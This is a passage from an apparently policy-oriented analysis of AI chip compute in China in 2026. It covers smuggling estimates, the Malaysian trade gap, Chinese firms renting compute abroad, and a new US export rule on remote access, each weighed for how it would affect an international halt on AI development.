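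Large private companies can obtain exceptions. Tom's Hardware reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, reviews each H200 purchase. Companies reportedly have US-licensed allowances of up to 100,000 chips each, and regulators want them to keep most of those chips in Hong Kong. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that total approvals might stay below 200,000, and that officials wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference.

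### Security or industrial policy

Beijing's main aim seems to be to protect Huawei's market without holding back Chinese AI developers. Officials have allowed the leading AI companies to use H200s for training, but they prefer Chinese chips for inference, which those chips already handle fairly well. If Beijing's main fear were a kill switch, it would probably keep Nvidia chips out of training at these companies, because a shutdown there would do great damage to China's AI program.

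The timing also suggests that the motive was not purely technical. China's regulator publicly raised the backdoor question just after the United States lifted its own ban on the H20, and after China had already bought about 1.5 million of the chips. In July 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that America wanted to sell China enough chips to make its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and pushed companies to buy fewer H20s.

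Security probably matters more for government systems. The advice against using H20s in government work and the ban in state-funded data centers are consistent with a fear of sabotage or spying. They would also guarantee orders for Huawei, so the rules alone cannot show which motive was stronger.

Even without a kill switch, a Chinese company that plans its data centers around Nvidia can lose its next order at any time, which gives Beijing another reason to avoid depending on Nvidia. The United States blocked H20 exports in April 2025 without disabling any installed chips, and Nvidia stopped H200 shipments in November 2026 despite having US licenses. Beijing would therefore probably keep many of its restrictions even if Nvidia could prove that its chips contain no backdoors.

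### Would a kill switch extend a halt into China?

Supporters of remote controls could argue that the United States should sell China chips that the US can turn off instead of ordinary ones. If China didn't join a halt, any H200 there without such controls could keep running, just like a Huawei chip. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had a reliable kill switch, a coalition could let them into China and still be able to stop them in an emergency.

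A chip with a kill switch helps a halt, though, only if it replaces one that the coalition could not stop. At present it probably would not. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output, so Huawei could probably sell every chip it makes even if Nvidia returned to the market. Chinese buyers still seem to want more chips than they can get, judging by prices. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA. So in the short run, Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia have probably reduced the amount of compute in China that a halt would not reach, although some buyers have turned to smuggled chips or data centers abroad.

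The effect could reverse over several years. Guaranteed demand for Chinese chips helps pay for the memory factories that Huawei needs. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that US restrictions strengthened Huawei. He wanted to sell more chips, but the mechanism is plausible. If fear of American chips eventually added about 1 million H100e of output, as much as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2028, the gain would exceed the entire Hong Kong stockpile. But Beijing was pursuing self-reliance in chips long before the H20 dispute, so fear of a kill switch can explain only part of Huawei's growth.

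Chips with a kill switch also become harder to sell in China as the switch becomes more effective. Chinese buyers might accept location software that they could turn off, but it would not stop the chips from running. An operating license would work even on a disconnected chip, but the Chinese government would have a strong reason to ban chips that need the US government's permission to run. Neither method would work on chips already in China unless their owners installed new firmware or someone hacked them.

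Chinese-made chips provided about half of the compute inside China in ChinaTalk's April count, so even a perfect kill switch in every foreign chip would have left that half running. To stop the Chinese-made chips, the coalition would need Beijing's cooperation just after disabling hundreds of thousands of Chinese-owned machines without permission.

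## Chips smuggled into China

In ChinaTalk's April count, about a quarter of the compute inside China was in chips that US law barred from going there. Epoch AI puts the share closer to a third. As with Huawei's chips, only Beijing could order the owners of smuggled chips to switch them off in a halt. But Huawei knows where it sent its chips, while the company that sold a smuggled chip often has the wrong buyer and country on record.

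### Why the last recorded owner is often wrong

A server can change hands several times between the factory and the data center. Nvidia sells chips to companies that build servers, which sell them to cloud providers, distributors and resellers, often abroad. Each seller knows its own customer and may have a written promise from that customer not to send the chips to China. An investigator can follow the chain only as far as the last company that reported its sale honestly. If a reseller or a shell company (one that exists mainly on paper) secretly passes the server on, the records still list the chips as being in Singapore or Malaysia.

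In November 2026, Bloomberg used serial numbers in Chinese documents to trace a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips to a data center in Shanghai. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, said it had legally shipped the unit to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The company had its export permits and a signed agreement against resale to restricted destinations. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. Before Bloomberg's trace, anyone counting chips from sales records would have counted the rack, about 180 H100e, in Malaysia.

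Countries on the smuggling routes often have different laws from the United States. Singapore prosecutes fraud but does not enforce unilateral US export controls, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips only since July 2025. Selling restricted chips inside China is legal. Some Chinese resellers also advertise them to Russia, though researchers could not confirm any delivery, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*.

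### Epoch AI's two counts of the same chips

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It counted chips missing from legal supply chains (diversion) and separately estimated how many restricted chips dealers inside China were selling (resale). Nearly every smuggled chip must be diverted from a legal supply chain and then sold to a Chinese buyer, so the two results should roughly agree.

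The diversion count starts from twelve cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. The cases range from a college student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting about 141,000 H100e. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000, so these two cases make up almost 90% of the total. No court had confirmed either when Epoch AI published its estimate. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also took about 20% off the whole list for false or exaggerated reports.

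The researchers then allowed for undetected smuggling. They assumed that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of all smuggling, so they multiplied the known cases by about four. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI based it partly on the rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a smuggler once can expose earlier shipments.

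This method gives a median of 530,000 H100e, which implies that the model counts about 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips, slightly under half, as having reached China. With that count, the total would be 1.3 million if investigators had found 10% of the trade and about 160,000 if they had found 80%. The published range for the diversion count is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of its width comes from a detection rate that the researchers had to guess.

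Epoch AI calculated the resale count by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers online, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. Epoch's model uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges, would have sold 120,000. A few very large dealers could raise the total considerably. One reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months of 2025, while the United States was blocking H20 sales. After adding about a fifth for buyers who don't use dealers, Epoch estimated a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

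To combine the two counts, the researchers averaged random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion count. The combined range is narrower because very low draws from both counts seldom coincide. This narrowing is reasonable only if the counts' errors are independent. They probably aren't, because five of the cases appear in both counts and both rely on much of the same reporting. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the combined range would be about 200,000 to 1.9 million, with a median around 600,000. Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, but neither count supports that much confidence on its own.

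The claim that smugglers supplied a third of China's compute is based on a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, alongside roughly 1.2 million that China had bought legally or made itself. The smuggled share would be about a fifth at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end. If the total also includes the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, the median share falls to 23%.

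### How the other estimates compare

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the think tank CNAS had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. They were very uncertain, and CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their range as 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used their result for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025.

| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
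|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 140,000 | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 169,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | None | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | None | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | None | 452,000 | 660,000 |

The two H100e figures based on the CNAS estimate differ because ChinaTalk counted every chip as equal to an H100, while CNAS thought that about a third were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed about 30% more chips than ChinaTalk did, and almost 20% more compute per chip because it thought half the chips were Blackwells.

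The three estimates are not independent, so their similar results are less reassuring than they look. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's resale count uses CNAS's ranges for how many dealers there are and how much they sell. If CNAS misjudged either one, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

None of the estimates covers 2026. If smuggling has continued at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the total would now be about 1.1 million H100e. Arrests may have slowed the trade, and the threefold rise in the price of H200 servers in China suggests that supply has not kept up with demand.

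### The Malaysian trade gap

Trade statistics provide some evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors or reporters. A direct shipment from Malaysia to China should appear twice, as a Malaysian export and a Chinese import. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion in server shipments from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion. At the prices in the smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 140,000 to 180,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of the median estimate for all smuggling.

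Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because a smuggler has to hide restricted chips from Malaysian officials but not Chinese ones. *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026 customs officers seized 72 servers with AI chips that the shipper had declared as "computer components". *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that officers seized 30 more in October and linked them to the same suspected syndicate. If those servers had left under a false description, Malaysia would not have recorded them as server exports. But officials have not named the destination, and both seizures came after the period in which the gap appeared. For most of 2024 and 2025, Malaysia did not require a permit for such shipments, so shippers had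 less reason to deceive its customs officers.

The gap may also have innocent causes. Malaysia assembles many servers. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production in Johor in 2023, and Supermicro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a Chinese company legally bought an ordinary server made in Johor and had it shipped through Hong Kong, China would record an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia might record an export to Hong Kong.

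Servers that only pass through Malaysia can also distort the statistics. Goods in a free trade zone do not legally count as imported, and honest traders use these zones to combine and reroute shipments (TNW, 2026). Customs codes group AI servers with other computers, so if two countries classify a shipment differently, AI hardware can appear to be missing. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia therefore received more than enough equipment to account for the gap, but its new data centers would also have needed a lot of it.

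Trade records often disagree for reasons unrelated to chips. The gap between US and Chinese records of American imports from China grew by $25 billion in one year, according to Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, which attributes such gaps partly to under-reporting of American imports. Under-reported imports would not explain the Malaysian gap, because the importing country recorded more than the exporter. Legal shipments through Hong Kong or Singapore are probably the best innocent explanation, and Malaysia's records of exports to those two places would help to test it. The gap makes large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more likely, but $3.2 billion is not a measure of how much was smuggled.

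### The main cases and what they prove

The Houston company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a smuggling scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. That figure includes attempted exports. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China, perhaps a third of what $160 million would have bought.

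The Supermicro case is more than 15 times as large by value but consists of allegations. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, an employee and an outside contractor with smuggling about $2.5 billion of servers through a company in Southeast Asia, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, though Epoch AI thinks other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion total arrived there.

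In October 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of the supplier Earthmade Computer with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore, Outlook India reports. In Singapore, five people and six companies face charges in a case that includes 917 servers sold by the firm Aperia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The Singapore charges are under local law, so convictions would not necessarily prove that the chips went to China.

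The main evidence against Megaspeed is that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled, though they could also have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not inspect. The Information alleges that a network linked to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 chips to China. Outlook India notes that Reuters could not verify this. The number is well above Megaspeed's known imports, so if it is right, other companies probably bought many of the chips.

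It is also unclear who owns Megaspeed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, a Chinese gaming company owned it until 2023, when it passed to Swiftdata, a Singaporean company whose ownership is unclear. The article summarizes research by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. It says the full $4.6 billion of hardware went to China, but C4ADS (2026) gives that figure for Megaspeed's imports into Southeast Asia.

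BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates on November 23, 2026, because they might divert chips, not because it had found that they did. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of the country, but his trade ministry said it had not cleared anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

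Epoch AI mentions another server company, Aivres, only as a reported supplier of Megaspeed. Aivres is not among the twelve alleged cases. Supplying Megaspeed, as Nvidia also did, does not show that a company knew where the chips would go.

### Nvidia in November 2026

In early November 2026, news reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. US authorities suspect her of being a Chinese spy, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). China calls the accusation groundless, and NPR said it could not verify the claims. Jensen Huang acknowledged extramarital affairs and resigned on November 12. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23 after President Trump intervened, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.

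The public record contains more about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed than about what Nvidia knew. Investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list the following month, according to The Free Press Journal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client and did enough to prevent leaks. Democratic lawmakers are examining whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation. These questions are not findings, and the criminal investigation the government announced concerns Megaspeed, not Nvidia.

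Megaspeed may still have obtained Nvidia hardware after Nvidia put it on a no-sell list. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit, according to The Straits Times. Several months after Nvidia's decision, Gigabyte shipped the rack that was later traced to Shanghai. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. The US government has since tightened its export rules for Southeast Asia.

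### What smuggling changes for a halt

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling had increased the compute inside China by more than half by the end of 2025, from about 1.2 million H100e to almost 1.9 million. The effect on training was probably larger. Most of China's legally imported chips that suit training were A100s, A800s and H800s, which total about 216,000 H100e. Smuggled chips would make up three-quarters of the total for these and smuggled chips combined at Epoch's median estimate, and more than half even at the low end of its range.

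Many of these chips may be too scattered for a frontier training run. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. A halt on inference would still have to cover scattered chips, because a rack like the one in Shanghai could probably run a copy of a large model by itself.

Smuggling can also make a halt look more successful than it is. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs are in China and the Malaysian government shuts down every data center it knows of, a coalition working from sales records would count about 111,000 H100e as stopped while they kept running. Correcting the records takes time. Senator Cotton's office (2025) raised concerns about Megaspeed in a letter to the Commerce Department thirteen months before the blacklisting. Singapore's authorities say they received little information or help from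 their American counterparts during a 2025 investigation, and Malaysia's trade minister is still urging Nvidia to say who its Malaysian buyers are.

Outsiders know very little about who holds the smuggled chips inside China. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips over about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid, the purchases and shipments together come to around 500 chips, or 0.1% of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved. Some of the purchases were small parts of much larger contracts. For example, a state telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring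 Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, traced 374 companies through more than 3,800 military and government procurement records, which at least gives analysts places to start.

Beijing could probably find many more of the chips. Its customs officers recorded the servers from Malaysia. Central bank records list up to $270 million of AI equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang used to raise financing, much of it at the Shanghai data center where Bloomberg traced the rack. Private owners have little legal reason to hide restricted chips from the Chinese government, but state-funded data centers do, because Beijing has told them to use only Chinese chips.

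## Chinese firms renting AI compute abroad

Chinese companies use restricted Nvidia chips over the internet by renting them in foreign data centers, mostly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that they rent compute equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, roughly fifteen times the compute at Huawei's Horinger campus. Governments other than China's could cut the power to these chips, which they could not do with Huawei's chips or smuggled ones.

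Chinese firms' renting of AI compute abroad grew out of a gap in US law. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies even in third countries, but its rule did not expressly cover selling those companies computing time, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centers there could serve Chinese customers who could no longer buy the chips.

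### Who could cut off a Chinese tenant

The simplest arrangement is to rent from a foreign cloud company that owns the chips and runs the servers, as ByteDance plans to do with a cluster of 36,000 Nvidia B200s at Aolani Cloud. The cloud company controls access, so it could probably lock a customer out within minutes of deciding to. If the company is American, the US government can order its headquarters to do so, and Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June shows that this can be done within 90 minutes. Aolani is a Southeast Asian company, so the US government would have to persuade it or go through the host government.

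A Chinese company can also lease a whole data center and control the servers inside. The landlord usually cannot log in to the servers, but it can cut their power within hours. Ending a lease in the normal way takes much longer. DayOne, a Singaporean data center company, told its banks that it would need up to 90 days to end its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. Speedmatrix had rented 18 MW, enough for roughly 14,000 to 21,000 H100e. A government order would probably let a landlord end a lease faster, because it would give the landlord a defense if the tenant sued.

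When a Chinese company buys chips through a subsidiary abroad, it both owns and uses them, so only the landlord, the power company or the host state could force it to stop. The United States has required a license for such purchases since November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. But in 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing a broader rule, which left it unclear whether the license requirement still applied. In the meantime, Chinese subsidiaries reportedly acquired hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed on May 31, 2026, that the requirement still applied. Its guidance did not require data centers to stop using or servicing the chips they already had, according to NTD's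 *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

Sometimes an intermediary runs the chips for the Chinese user, as Speedmatrix reportedly did for Alibaba at the YTL site in Johor. The intermediary could lock its customer out in minutes, but a government would first have to find out who the customer is. An analyst told The Jakarta Post that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Finding one tenant could therefore take weeks. Shutting down the whole data center would be faster but would also stop every other customer's work.

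Nvidia has some influence over all four arrangements. In November it told data center operators that non-Chinese companies must account for 51% of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia can refuse to sell new chips to an operator that ignores this requirement, but that would not cut off the operator's existing tenants.

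### How much compute Chinese firms rent

In ChinaTalk's November model, rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute supply and a third of its frontier-usable compute (chips in clusters of more than 2,000). The second share is higher because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

In April ChinaTalk estimated the rented share at more than a third, and it attributes the fall since then to a new model. Its estimate of rented compute rose from 1.03 million to about 1.2 million H100e, so the share fell only because the estimate for chips inside China rose much more. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, about 4.8 million H100e are inside China, compared with 1.8 million in the April estimate.

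An increase of 3 million is hard to explain. Huawei's production, smuggling at the 2025 rate, H200 imports and smaller Chinese chipmakers would together have added perhaps 1.4 million since the end of 2025, bringing the stock inside China to 3.2 million and the rented share to 27%. China's official figure for September points to a smaller stock, about 2.6 million H100s if officials count 16-bit operations, which would make the rented share 32%. New chips in China therefore explain part of the fall, but the rest probably comes from changes in how ChinaTalk counts. A rented share of a quarter to a third fits the other evidence better than a fifth.

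The amount of rented compute is uncertain too. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. If Chinese companies rent 1.2 million H100e now, they would have rented only about 500,000 at the start of the year. That is half of ChinaTalk's April median of about 1 million and below its 90% range. If the April median was right, they would now rent about 1.7 million.

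Another estimate can be made from the power these firms lease. Before the US tightened its rules, SemiAnalysis predicted that China's largest cloud companies would double their leasing abroad to nearly 4 GW by 2029. That implies they lease almost 2 GW today, enough to run 1.5 million H100e if the chips are H100s, or 2.3 million H100e if they are Nvidia's newer B300s. This estimate is likely too high, because some of the leased power is probably used for ordinary servers or reserved for empty halls, although it leaves out smaller Chinese developers.

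| Basis of the estimate | Rented compute (H100e) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity in Johor and Batam, January–October 2026 | 0.7 million | Leaves out older and untracked sites; tenants inferred |
| ChinaTalk's April count | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) | Known projects multiplied by a guess |
| ChinaTalk's November model | 1.2 million | Hard to reconcile with the April count |
| April median plus new capacity | 1.7 million | April median may be too high |
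| Leased power | 1.5–2.3 million | Not all of the power runs AI chips |

The 1.2 million figure is a reasonable middle estimate, but the true number could be between about 0.7 million and 2 million. Even the low end depends on ChinaTalk having identified the tenants correctly.

Chinese developers seem to use at least some foreign chips for their best models. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs, according to ChinaTalk. The United States has not allowed Blackwell sales to China, so the labs must have rented or smuggled the chips. DePue's evidence cannot show which they did, and smuggling is plausible because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were probably Blackwells.

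### Johor and Batam

Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne owns two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas. Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, owns the third, MY06. An Oracle site in Batam accounts for most of the rest. The total compute that Chinese firms rent abroad is probably less concentrated, because Epoch AI is more likely to miss small sites and clusters run by intermediaries.

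The link to China is inferred at all four sites. It is strongest for DayOne, which gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk thinks this is ByteDance, and few other companies fit the description. But the revenue figure covers all of DayOne, so it does not prove that ByteDance uses the AI chips at Nusajaya or Kempas. At MY06, an intermediary may have operated between the landlord and the final user, since Megaspeed once planned to rent 68.4 MW from Bridge in Malaysia. Bridge removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian facilities in February 2026.

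Oracle had also reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but it canceled the deal in early November after US officials raised concerns. If the chips were Blackwells, the lease would have provided about 250,000 H100e, a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rented compute. Oracle canceled before Washington had issued any new rule, which suggests that the US government can influence American cloud companies abroad quite easily. The cancellation doesn't show how fast Oracle could cut off a customer that was already running a model.

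### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule classifies companies by where their ultimate parent is headquartered, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

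BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is about 760 H100s, or just over four racks of 72 Blackwell chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that dividing the chips among several sites does not avoid the threshold if the sites work as one system, because BIS adds up their computing power. A cluster just below the threshold could still reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 15 days.

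Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could limit an operator's future chip shipments but would not stop its installed chips from running. It is unclear which existing contracts qualify for the 90 days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

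Exporters must also find out how a data center checks its customers and whether any customers have Chinese owners. If the data center will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The check extends to customers' customers, so a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for Alibaba would count toward the threshold.

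Any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a license, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Exporters must report these exempt shipments every month, including the number of chips, their total processing performance (TPP) and their destination, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which the rule's summary does not mention.

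The rule exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses the next video on TikTok. The system must only rank, filter or suggest things, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. This exemption could matter a lot in Johor if ByteDance is DayOne's main customer. McGuire warns that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The same chips could run a recommender system one day and a language model the next, so BIS would need to check how tenants use them.

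The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to address this. The rental limits do not exempt American companies' data centers abroad, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS also tightened its rules for factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A January 2025 rule requires these factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless they can show otherwise (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The new rule removes two ways to show otherwise for designers in China and several other countries, who will generally need BIS approval instead. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited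 by ChinaTalk. This part of the rule helps a halt more clearly than the rental limits do, because the AI chips it blocks could have gone straight to data centers in China.

### Doubts about enforcement

BIS may not have the authority to regulate rentals. It previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and Congress has not passed a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access, as WilmerHale points out. BIS now argues that a license was already required if a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

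According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department has to enforce it. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce it firmly, especially since President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang a week later.

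The Jakarta Post reports that Malaysia's trade ministry had not issued an official notice about the rule by late November because it was still seeking clarification from Washington. According to The Business Times, YTL says the rule does not affect its business of providing space and power. That may be too optimistic, because WilmerHale reads the rule as covering anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware.

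Banks and investors may act before BIS does. After Bridge removed Megaspeed, American banks that had lent to its Malaysian facility tightened the wording of their loan documents. DayOne's planned US stock market listing is on hold, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company must cut all links to Megaspeed to win investors back.

### The applications BIS returned

Some Chinese companies wanted to own chips in Southeast Asia instead of renting them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), announced the release of license records on November 19. According to ChinaTalk, the records show that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. By ChinaTalk's estimate, that is nearly as much compute as Chinese companies rent worldwide. BIS returned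 all the applications without action, neither approving nor formally denying them.

Over roughly the same period, BIS approved the sale of about 880,000 chips to China. These sales would make an emergency halt harder to enforce, because only Beijing could stop the chips from being used once they were in China. Few of them have reached the mainland so far.

### What a rental ban would do to a halt

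A ban on rentals would slow Chinese AI developers. ChinaTalk calculates that each tenth of China's rented compute blocked by the ban would put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in ChinaTalk's headline would require blocking somewhat more than half of the rented compute. Chinese models would probably be delayed less than compute, since Chinese developers can learn from American models or steal them.

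The effect on a halt depends on where the chips go. If other customers take over the clusters in Johor, the chips will stay in the same buildings and be no harder to switch off. But an operator that loses its Chinese tenants and cannot replace them may be tempted to sell its chips into China, where restricted chips fetch high prices. If smugglers got a tenth of the rented chips, about 120,000 H100e would move to China, one and a half times the compute at Horinger.

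Chinese developers would look for other sources of compute. Huawei is probably too short of memory to replace much of the rented compute in the next year or two, though extra orders could help it expand later. Developers could also rent many unconnected clusters below the threshold, but replacing 1.2 million H100e this way would take nearly 1,600 clusters. A coalition would have trouble finding even a few dozen, and each could run copies of a finished model. If developers moved to data centers in Virginia instead, a halt would become easier because the US government would have authority over the buildings.

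Rented compute is easier to stop only if the host government cooperates, and the host is Malaysia for nearly all of the compute at the tracked sites. Cutting off the tenants would interrupt any training run there. It would do less to stop the use of a finished model, because a Chinese company would probably have a copy of the weights in China and could run the model on other chips.

If the only goal were to make an emergency halt work, letting Chinese companies rent compute at a few large, known sites would probably be better than driving them out. BIS could do this under the new rule because it decides license applications case by case. It could require operators to identify every user and to prove in drills that they can cut any user off within an hour. Chinese developers would still depend on machines that a coalition could stop, but the United States would give up part of the lead that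 the rule is meant to secure.

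## Malaysia, Indonesia and India as data-center hosts

Malaysia, Indonesia and India host roughly 1.2 million H100e of AI compute, about 3% of the world's estimated stock in late 2026, and most of it is in Malaysia. A cautious planner might count all of it as uncovered, assuming that none of the three would join a US-led halt because they belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that stay out of military blocs. That is probably too pessimistic, since American companies own some of the chips and Malaysia's government has said it will follow US chip rules.

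### Malaysia's installed capacity and its approved projects

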